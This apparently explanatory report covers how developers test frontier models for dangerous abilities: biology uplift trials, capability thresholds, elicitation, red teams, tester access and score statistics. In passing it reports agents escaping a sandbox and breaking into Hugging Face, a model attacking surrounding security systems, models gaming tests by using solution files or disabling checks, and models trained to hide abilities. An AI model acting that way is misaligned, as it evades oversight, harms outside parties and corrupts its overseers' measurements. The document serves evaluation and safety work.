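Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows what such scores look like in practice. Anthropic used only automated tests for biological risk, because it judged that the model did not go beyond the abilities of an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5. These are the tests for known biological weapons:

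| Test | Score that Anthropic considers notable | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long agent tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | Success for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 7 of 10 |

The model scored more than two and a half times the experts' average on the virology questions. But Anthropic says it is still hard to be fully confident whether the model would significantly help a novice with a weapon, so the company treats it as if it would, as a precaution. Nobody has established what score on a virology test corresponds to a given level of success in a laboratory, and a trial with human participants is the most direct way to find out.

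### The novice laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all a four-hour lesson in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

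The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, so participants had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

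Only four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect even a doubling of the odds, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The separate tasks show some signs of a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The language-model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. That count exaggerates how consistent the benefit was, because people who complete an early step are more likely to reach the later ones.

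Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They conclude that average effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely, but warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. It tested ordinary novices with models from mid-2025, and newer models, specialised biology tools or better-trained users could change the result. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

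### Why written tests show larger effects

Studies of written work have found much larger effects. CSIS cites research reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference in success rates was smaller, because odds compare successes with failures rather than with all attempts. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, their odds would be 1 to 4, and 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

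In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with language models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The comparison with experts favored the novices, because the experts could not use language models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

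This study and the laboratory trial both offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results. A better explanation is that laboratory work takes more than the correct answer a written test requires. A person also has to act on the answer, see whether the cells look healthy and keep them free of contamination for weeks. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

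Novices also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, errors that an expert might have noticed. The language-model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks using technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask.

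This second problem affected written work too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. If people learn to use the models better, or an interface guides them, part of the gap could close without any change in the models.

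The two kinds of result are compatible, and a developer needs both. The written studies are the relevant evidence for an actor who can't write a protocol, and they suggest a large effect. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a better guide for someone who has a protocol but has never worked in a laboratory. The gap between written and practical results should be smaller in cybersecurity, where the whole operation takes place on computers and the model can carry out the steps itself.

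### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI has two capability thresholds in cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in practice. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

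- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats both conditions and applies the Critical level for the first time, to GPT-6 Astra. A model could meet the first condition by producing a large stock of attacks for people to use, even if it couldn't plan a campaign. The second condition covers a model that plans and runs the campaign itself.

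Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons differ mainly in who the actor is and what is stopping them. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophe and then use it. CB-2 covers new weapons and well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place at every stage from design to use.

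The laboratory trial therefore provides evidence about CB-1 but almost no evidence about CB-2, because a team with its own laboratory and trained staff can already do most of the steps on which the novices got stuck. CSIS describes research from 2026 in which scientists used language models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so it would be out of reach for a novice, but it shows what models can add to a capable team.

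Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. The cyber level has similar wording but doesn't specify a type of actor. A model reaches the manipulation level if it systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe.

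All of these definitions depend on words such as "significantly", "many" and "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published policies of 12 developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because their thresholds often used subjective terms with nothing to measure. The grades cover only the written policies, and a company may do more or less in practice. OpenAI does quantify severe harm, but it gives no number for how much more likely the harm must become.

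There is a case for loose wording, because a policy rule such as "0.80 on the virology tasks" is clear but depends on a test whose relation to real harm is uncertain, and better tests would soon make it obsolete. But loose wording leaves the decision to a company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept its word. A reasonable compromise is to keep the threshold loosely worded but publish a precise score for each test before the results. If the company then decides that a model above the score is still below the threshold, outsiders can at least see that it has to explain why.

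### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may only have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. OpenAI likewise treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may get out of a model later.

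A task meant to rule a dangerous ability in should therefore be at least as hard as the real step, while a task meant to rule it out should be easier, so that a model that fails the task would probably fail the real step too. Suppose the practice networks in the hospital example have no security staff watching for intruders. A model that can't take over an unwatched network is unlikely to take over a watched one, provided the testers made a serious effort to get it to succeed. But success on an unwatched network wouldn't prove that the model could take over a real hospital's network.

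As models improve, they pass the easier tasks. The developer then loses its evidence that they are safe, but passing these tasks does not prove that they are dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was in this position on August 7, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Confirming that it had took more than three weeks of further testing.

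Anthropic was in a similar position with CB-2. In one of its tests, a model must work out how unfamiliar RNA sequences behave and design better ones. Anthropic calls success on this test "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. On average, Claude Opus 5 did better than three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken it, so the test could no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, partly because it seemed weaker than Mythos 5 at long projects. In a 24-hour protein design exercise, Mythos 5 produced all 30 requested designs. One attempt by an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs, and another produced none. Three runs are weak evidence for such an important decision, and the comparison with Mythos 5 helps only if Mythos 5 is below the threshold.

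### Easier tasks as an early warning

Easier tasks can also give a developer time to prepare. If a model must master one skill before it can do something dangerous, the developer can test for that skill, called a precursor, and start work on safeguards when it appears. Google sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model if it, or a later version, might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert and the critical level is the safety buffer. A simple way to calculate where the alert should go is

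alert score = dangerous score − (monthly gain × months between tests) − margin

Suppose a score of 60% on some test would indicate danger, scores have been rising by 5 points a month, and the developer tests every three months. Scores could rise 15 points between tests, so if the developer allows another 10 points for better ways of using the model, it should set the alert score at 35%. When progress speeds up, the developer has to test more often or lower the alert score, and Google says it may do either.

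Barnett and Thiergart object that the approach assumes the precursor ability will appear well before the dangerous one. The gap between them may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two tests. The two abilities may also appear together because they have a common cause. For example, a new training method that makes models better at long tasks in general could improve both at the same time, and the developer would get no warning.

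A dangerous ability can't appear before its precursor if every route to it requires that precursor, but a developer may have only one route in mind. For example, a developer might test whether a model can find weaknesses in software, as a precursor to taking over a network. A model that is poor at this might instead persuade an employee to reveal a password. Even where the order is certain, the dangerous ability could appear only a day after the precursor.

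How much a missed warning matters depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a thorough test just before release can still catch an ability that appeared suddenly, before criminals can misuse the released model. This requires, they add, that the testers are better than the criminals at finding the model's abilities and that nobody steals the model before release. If the danger is that the model will act harmfully by itself, a test before release may come too late, because the developer will already have run the model during training and internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, happened during an internal evaluation.

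### Abilities nobody thought to list

Every step so far starts from a harm that someone has already identified. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies' policies focus on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to grow because models learn from a far wider range of material than any person does. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that human experts had missed, in which case no one would have written a test for it.

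Requirements such as OpenAI's can also keep a recognised danger off the main list because nobody can yet measure it well. OpenAI puts such dangers in a separate group for further research. This group includes nuclear and radiological threats (partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified) and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. This sensibly avoids meaningless tests, but the seriousness of a danger has little to do with how easily a developer can measure it.

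Expert probing is the most useful kind of test here, because an expert can follow up on something odd that a fixed test would miss. Companies can also base tests on incidents. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to test whether a model attacks the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's announcement describes no similar test of whether agents would again organise themselves through a message board.

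## Drawing out the model's full ability

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the result is hard to interpret until the testers know why it failed. The developer who built 20 practice networks, for example, decided that four successes would require stronger safeguards. In the first run, the model takes over only one network. The developer reads the records of the other 19 attempts and finds that the model refused to attack in six and ran out of tokens in three. In four more, a bug garbled its commands on the way to the practice computers. The model made a real mistake in the remaining six, so the test measured its ability on only seven networks.

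A criminal who got hold of the model would try to fix the other 13 failures, so METR (2024) recommends measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of improvement. Someone may steal the model, or download it if the developer releases its weights, and then retrain it. Even if nobody outside the company can retrain it, users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they will find. Outside testers may also worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Such cheating is harder if the testers try to improve the model's performance.

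In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute compares the possible gains from elicitation to the effect of training a model with 5 to 20 times as much computing power.

### How far two teams' scores can differ

The clearest evidence comes from cases where two teams tested the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes one such case on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. Anthropic scored 0.21 with Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, while METR had already scored 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic scored 0.24 with the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the two teams' scores for the same model was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

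Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but acknowledges there may have been a good reason for the difference. The gap matters because, according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The newer model's score would have more than doubled if METR's methods had added as much to it as they did to the older model's.

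Meta's case is more extreme. The company used cyber tests to rule out dangerous abilities in one of its models. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its tests did not support it.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the gap can be rather than how large it usually is. They are also out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's later test records, lists an average pass rate of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the seven RE-Bench tasks. This scoring counts each attempt as a pass or a failure, so the figure is not comparable with 0.21 or 0.51. But better elicitation can barely raise the score of a model that passes nearly every time, so testers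 would need harder tasks to find a gap.

### Practice tasks and refusals

The developer in the example can't fix the 13 avoidable failures and then report a new score on the same 20 networks. Some of the fixes might work only on those networks, so the new score could overstate the model's ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes reusing tasks in this way as one of the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation. The group, through which nine countries and the European Union develop testing methods, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Testers use two to five tasks to become familiar with the model's behaviour, 70–80% to tune their methods and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They don't look at the final set until they have finished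 tuning.

Splitting 20 networks this way would leave only about four to six for the final test, too few for a threshold of four successes. The percentages are only a starting point, and the number of tasks in each set matters more. Since the developer has already read the records from the first 20 networks, it should use those networks for tuning and build 20 new ones for the final test.

Refusals are usually the easiest failures to remove. The developer tests a helpful-only version of the model, which has been trained to follow instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also switches off any separate classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. The developer wants to find out whether the model needs safeguards, and if it tested the released version with safeguards on, a low score might only show that they work.

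Refusals and provider safeguards can lower a model's score considerably. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. If such a detector stopped 30% of attempts at random, a model that could otherwise solve half the exercises would score only 35%.

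A model can also fail to try without openly refusing. METR's examples include a model that wrongly claims it can't use the internet, and one that does part of the task and suggests that someone else finish it. METR expects a small amount of further training to remove such habits. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that an unwanted habit has to show up during helpful-only training for the training to correct it. A general reluctance to do harm would probably show up, as long as the developer includes some dangerous tasks. A reluctance that appears only on the few tasks in the final test could survive the training.

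### Tools, time and attempts

Next, the model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. At a minimum, METR wants the scaffold to let the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the results, and keep track of a task too long to fit into its context (the amount of text it can process at once). The AI Security Institute's techniques also include prompting the model to break a task into parts and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, METR wants the developer to use the one that performs best.

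Drawing out each model's full ability can conflict with comparing models fairly. A prompt written for one model may work poorly with another, and the second model's low score would then be a poor measure of its ability. The International Network recommends always grading answers the same way, but allowing the prompt and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do.

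Testers also need to check that they have the right model and that it is working properly. Companies that run a model for customers may store its weights less precisely to save money, or allow it less context, and either can make it less capable. Testers can detect this by running a short trial and comparing the results with the developer's published scores for the same tasks, if there are any. METR would also be suspicious if a new model were noticeably worse than older ones at basic skills such as following instructions and using its tools.

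The model then needs enough computing to finish the task. METR's (2024) companion protocol for testing autonomous abilities sets the budget for each task to at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. If a specialist charging $100 an hour would need eight hours, the model gets at least $1,600 worth of computing. A smaller budget could make a model look incapable of something that an attacker would pay for. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before they answer, and testers should report which setting they used, since more reasoning generally improves results.

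The number of attempts can matter even more. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. According to Stein-Perlman, it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Which figure is more relevant depends on the threat. A programmer who can run each version of a program and keep the best one benefits from every extra attempt, but an intruder may get only one if a failed break-in alerts the victim's security staff.

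### Finding the avoidable failures

Even with a good set-up, some failures will say little about ability, and testers have to read the transcripts to find them. METR sorts failures by how easily somebody could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it wherever it occurs, including in the final test |
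| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Reduce it during tuning and accept what remains, or fix it everywhere |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it during tuning, but leave it alone in the final test |

Trade-offs need separate treatment from spurious failures because a fix for one task may cause failures on another. For example, a model that checks its work less will finish sooner but miss more mistakes. The fix for a spurious failure, by contrast, works on almost any task. When the failure comes from the model's habits rather than a bug, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct it. Such a failure should also recur in the same direction, as when a model repeatedly underestimates how hard tasks are.

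The AI Security Institute's transcripts contain several possible spurious failures. The testers had told the agents to use a tool at every turn, but two of them did so in less than half of their turns. Several agents often gave up on difficult exercises, and about 30% of their messages claimed that the task was impossible with the information provided. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model gives up on the task with plenty of its budget left. But it treats abandoning one approach too soon as a trade-off, because a model that never abandoned an approach would waste its budget on hopeless ideas.

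METR's rules allow testers to handle a spurious failure in the final test by fixing the problem and running the task again, patching it and letting the model continue from that point, or counting the attempt as a success. The choice can decide the result. If the run with 13 avoidable failures had been the final test, counting them all as successes would have raised the total from 1 to 14. If the developer had instead fixed the problems and retested the model on those 13 networks, and the model had succeeded at the same rate as in its seven fair attempts, it would have gained only about two successes. Its total would have been about three, just below the threshold of four.

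Counting spurious failures as successes takes little effort and is reasonable if the total still stays below the threshold. Otherwise, a rerun is worth the effort. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that this method can overstate a model's ability if testers mistake real failures for spurious ones. When METR published the elicitation guidelines in 2024, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or checked by experiment that the categories behave as it expected.

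Testers can rarely read every transcript. Many of the AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts were as long as a novel. Testers can have a language model search for refusals, formatting errors and cases where the tested model gave up, provided they check a sample of its judgements against human judgements.

### Fine-tuning on the task

The most powerful step is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on tasks like those in the test. *The Elicitation Game* compared elicitation methods on model organisms, here models that researchers had trained to hide an ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought the ability back, but steering, which alters the model's activations as it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked. Combining methods also helped, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. Because researchers hid these abilities on purpose,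 the results may not carry over exactly to abilities that nobody has yet brought out.

Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new. If the developer trains the model on a hundred practice networks and it then takes over most of the final 20, it may have learned how from the training. Whether this matters depends on who can retrain the model. If the developer plans to release the weights, criminals can run the same training, so a skill that is easy to teach is as dangerous as one the model already has. If the weights stay on secure servers and customers can't fine-tune the model, the test result may overstate what customers could get the model to do.

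Training can also fail to bring out an ability, and Redwood Research is particularly concerned about ordinary technical reasons for this. Developers often train a model to imitate people who are good at a task, but the best approach for a model may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, for instance, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model that learned to copy the humans might do worse than one left to work in its own way.

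Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results however it gets them, avoids this problem but needs a way to recognise a good result. This is easy when the goal is to open a protected file, but much harder when people have to judge the quality of a plan, because training may then teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Redwood Research expects this may become a problem only when models are far better than people, since a person can spend a week judging something a model produced in five minutes.

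### When to stop

A natural rule is to stop when further effort no longer raises the score. If the model takes over one of the tuning networks, then five, then seven as the developer improves the set-up, and stays at seven through two more rounds of changes, another week of the same work will probably add little. But a flat score may only mean that the team has run out of ideas. Anthropic's testers could have reached a plateau on RE-Bench well below the score METR had already achieved.

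METR's stopping rule is based on failures instead. Testers continue until they have fixed every spurious failure in the tuning tasks. They must also have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing after that. This exception keeps the work from going on forever, but it also means that testers may stop while the score is still rising.

METR therefore also asks the more demanding question of whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's performance on the final test. The testers have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a well-known model first, to see whether the procedure gives a sensible score.

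Some patterns in the results should make the testers doubt them:

- The model often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- It does much better on the tuning tasks than on the final ones, which suggests that the improvements fit only the tuning tasks.
- Its scores on one task vary wildly, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, perhaps because the software sometimes crashes or the instructions are ambiguous.
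- The total is much lower after the testers removed or repeated some attempts, which METR regards as evidence that they manipulated the result.

Chance also affects the decision to stop, because a model can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another with identical instructions. If a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, METR tells the developer to repeat all the tasks until the whole range of plausible scores is below that threshold, with a statistical correction for the repeated checking. A developer that doesn't want to pay for the repeated runs has to treat the model as above the threshold.

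OpenAI treats one round of elicitation as only a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later find a better method, however careful the testers are. METR asks testers who add a safety margin for such improvements to declare that they believe it is large enough.

### Standing in for a person or for the model

Redwood Research argues that a developer can still set an upper bound for a particular deployment by replacing the suspected source of danger with something at least as dangerous. The right replacement depends on whether that source is a human user or the model's own behaviour.

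To bound what a human user could get from the model, the developer employs a red team, a group of people who try to misuse it. The bound holds if the red team has more skill and time than the criminals it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try and would also be more skilled. A team of novices would be inadequate, because the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often failed to get the models' best answers. Even the 100 contractors might not be as capable as a government's hackers.

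To bound what the model itself might do, the developer has to allow for behaviour that never appeared in testing but is triggered by something in real use. For example, a model that writes a company's software might start to insert hidden weaknesses when it sees the company's real files. Having more people write prompts can't rule this out, because they may never reproduce the trigger. The developer instead needs a stand-in that behaves as badly from the start as the model might in the worst case. The developer could prompt or train a copy of the model to insert as many weaknesses as it can, then measure how many get past the company's checks. If the copy tries as hard as the original ever would and is at least as good at inserting weaknesses undetected, the result is an upper bound for the original.

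The second stand-in, a trained copy of the model, is harder to justify than the first, a red team in place of a criminal gang. A developer can compare the red team's size and experience with the gang's, but it can't directly observe the model's worst behaviour. It therefore has to argue that the copy's training brought out everything the original could do. This argument is weakest for abilities in which models may be better than people, because nobody knows how well the copy should perform at its best.

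Both bounds apply only while conditions stay the same. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine learning research community, which keeps inventing better scaffolds and training methods. It proposes repeating the tests as methods improve, with the red team using the same published research as the criminals. This works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it after a worrying result. Once the weights are released, the developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

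### What outside testers may do

Outside testers can carry out these steps only if the developer gives them enough access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
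|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can do with the model | Question it before release, including a helpful-only version; read its raw reasoning; switch safety classifiers on and off | Fine-tune it on their own data; see the probabilities of its output tokens; change how it selects them | Read and change its activations; design their own training objective; examine the safety classifiers directly |
| What the developer tells them | The model's standing instructions and tools; dangerous topics in its training data; brief statements about internal test results | The settings used in real operation; a detailed description of internal test methods | The contents of the training data in detail; the design of the scaffold; full internal reports and transcripts |
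| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater abilities | Models with a very large jump in ability, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

Level 1 access is enough for most of the steps described so far. Testers can remove refusals, build a scaffold, allow repeated attempts and read the model's reasoning from failed attempts. But they need Level 2 access to fine-tune the model. If only fine-tuning brings out an ability, as with the code-writing task in *The Elicitation Game*, testers with Level 1 access could miss it however much time they have. They would also find it harder to catch a developer that had trained its model to fail their tests.

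The levels are partly an interpretation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access but does not define it precisely. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 1 the minimum under the code and Level 2 the current state of the art. They know of no outside testers who have had Level 3 access to a model with secret weights.

In practice, time may be the tighter limit. The code considers 20 working days appropriate for most tests, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Testers with so little time usually have to rely on existing tests and simple prompts, because they can't build a new scaffold or repeat attempts that went wrong. With a longer period, the developer may have to delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version.

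Developers also have security reasons to limit access. Testers could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version for a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and logging their activity. They conclude that developers could offer Level 2 access now. This seems right for models near a capability threshold, where a missed ability could do far more damage than a leaked design detail.

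### Making the test environment safe

Elicitation makes accidents during testing more dangerous. The model no longer refuses, it has tools and a large budget, and it may have been told to attack something. OpenAI's agents were in this position when they escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

A mistake in the set-up can also turn a practice attack into a real one, even if the model never breaks out of the test environment. If the practice network is connected to the internet and one of its invented addresses belongs to a real company, a model that follows its instructions correctly may attack that company. Telling the model to stay inside the test does little to prevent this, because the model can't reliably tell where the test ends.

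Models can get high scores without solving the task, which makes the scores unreliable as a measure of ability. The International Network lists several ways this happens, such as searching for the answers online, using solution files left in the test environment, or disabling the checks that the model's work should pass. It recommends cutting off internet access wherever the task doesn't require it, isolating the environment carefully, and searching the transcripts for cheating.

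Too much isolation can make a model seem less capable than it is. METR lists an accidentally over-restrictive sandbox among the causes of spurious failures, since a model may fail only because it can't install a common program. Testers can put copies of the necessary software inside the sandbox, but any service that fetches more from outside gives the model a possible way out, as OpenAI's package store did.

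Before a full run, testers should use every tool the model will have to try to reach the internet and the company's network from inside the sandbox. A trial with a few harmless tasks can then show whether the tools work and the logs are complete. During the test, a separate system outside the sandbox should record all network traffic and cut the connection if any goes to an address that isn't on an approved list. Someone with the authority to stop the run also has to be on duty throughout the test, including at weekends.

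## Reading the scores

Suppose the developer with the practice networks finalizes the set-up, builds 20 new networks and runs the final test. Stronger safeguards are required if the model takes control of at least four networks, a success rate of 20%, and it takes control of three. The model's true success rate may still be 20% or higher, because a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would take control of three or fewer networks in about 41% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 30% would do so in about 11%.

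### What a few attempts can rule out

The calculation is simplest when a model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible rate is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all of 100 attempts, that limit falls to about 3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit when the number is large.) To claim from 20 attempts, with the same confidence, that the rate on the practice networks is below 20%, the developer would need to see no successes. Even one is too many, because a model with a true rate of 20% would get one or none about 7% of the time.

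When some attempts succeed, the plausible range for the true success rate is a 95% confidence interval. Its lower end is the rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a result no better would have the same chance. For three successes in 20 attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many attempts.

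Chance has little effect on the scores in a very large test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked its models to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. If the vulnerabilities are independent, the margins of error are about 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. The gap can look small or large depending on the measure, since Claude Mythos 5.2 found 10% more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 and missed 44% fewer.

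A narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance. These vulnerabilities were public, so a model might have read about some of them in training, and adding more public vulnerabilities to the test would not fix that problem.

### One attempt or thirty

If each attempt has a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

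A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts. In test reports, "pass@1" is the success rate on a single attempt, and "pass@30" is the share of tasks solved at least once in 30 attempts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 93% and a pass@30 of 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises.

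It is risky to calculate the share of tasks a model will solve at least once in repeated attempts from its average success rate, or vice versa. Suppose two models each have an average success rate of 5% over 100 tasks. The first has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so in 30 attempts per task it will solve about 79 of them at least once. The second always solves the same five tasks and never solves the other 95, so after 30 attempts it will still have solved only five. Repeated attempts would therefore help an attacker only with the first model.

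Some reports give the best score from many attempts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of its automated tests of AI research ability 30 times and usually reported the maximum. This is a cautious choice for a test meant to rule out danger, because the maximum is less likely to understate what the model can do. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, so a best-of-30 score for one model isn't comparable with a best-of-five score for another.

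### Why 300 attempts may count as ten

These calculations assume that each attempt provides new information. Attempts at the same task usually don't, because a model that knows the trick will succeed nearly every time and a model that doesn't will keep failing. Different tasks can overlap too, for example if five of them depend on the same weakness in a web server. Statisticians estimate how many independent attempts a set of related ones is worth with the formula

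effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number in each related group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds in half of the 300. The margin of error depends heavily on ρ:

| Similarity within a task (ρ) | Effective number of attempts | Score with 95% margin |
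|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 50% ± 6 points |
| 0.3 | 31 | 50% ± 18 points |
| 1 | 10 | 50% ± 31 points |

In the last row, the model always solves five tasks and always fails the other five. The testers know exactly how it does on these ten tasks but very little about how it would do on others of the same kind. More attempts at the same ten would not help, so the testers need more tasks.

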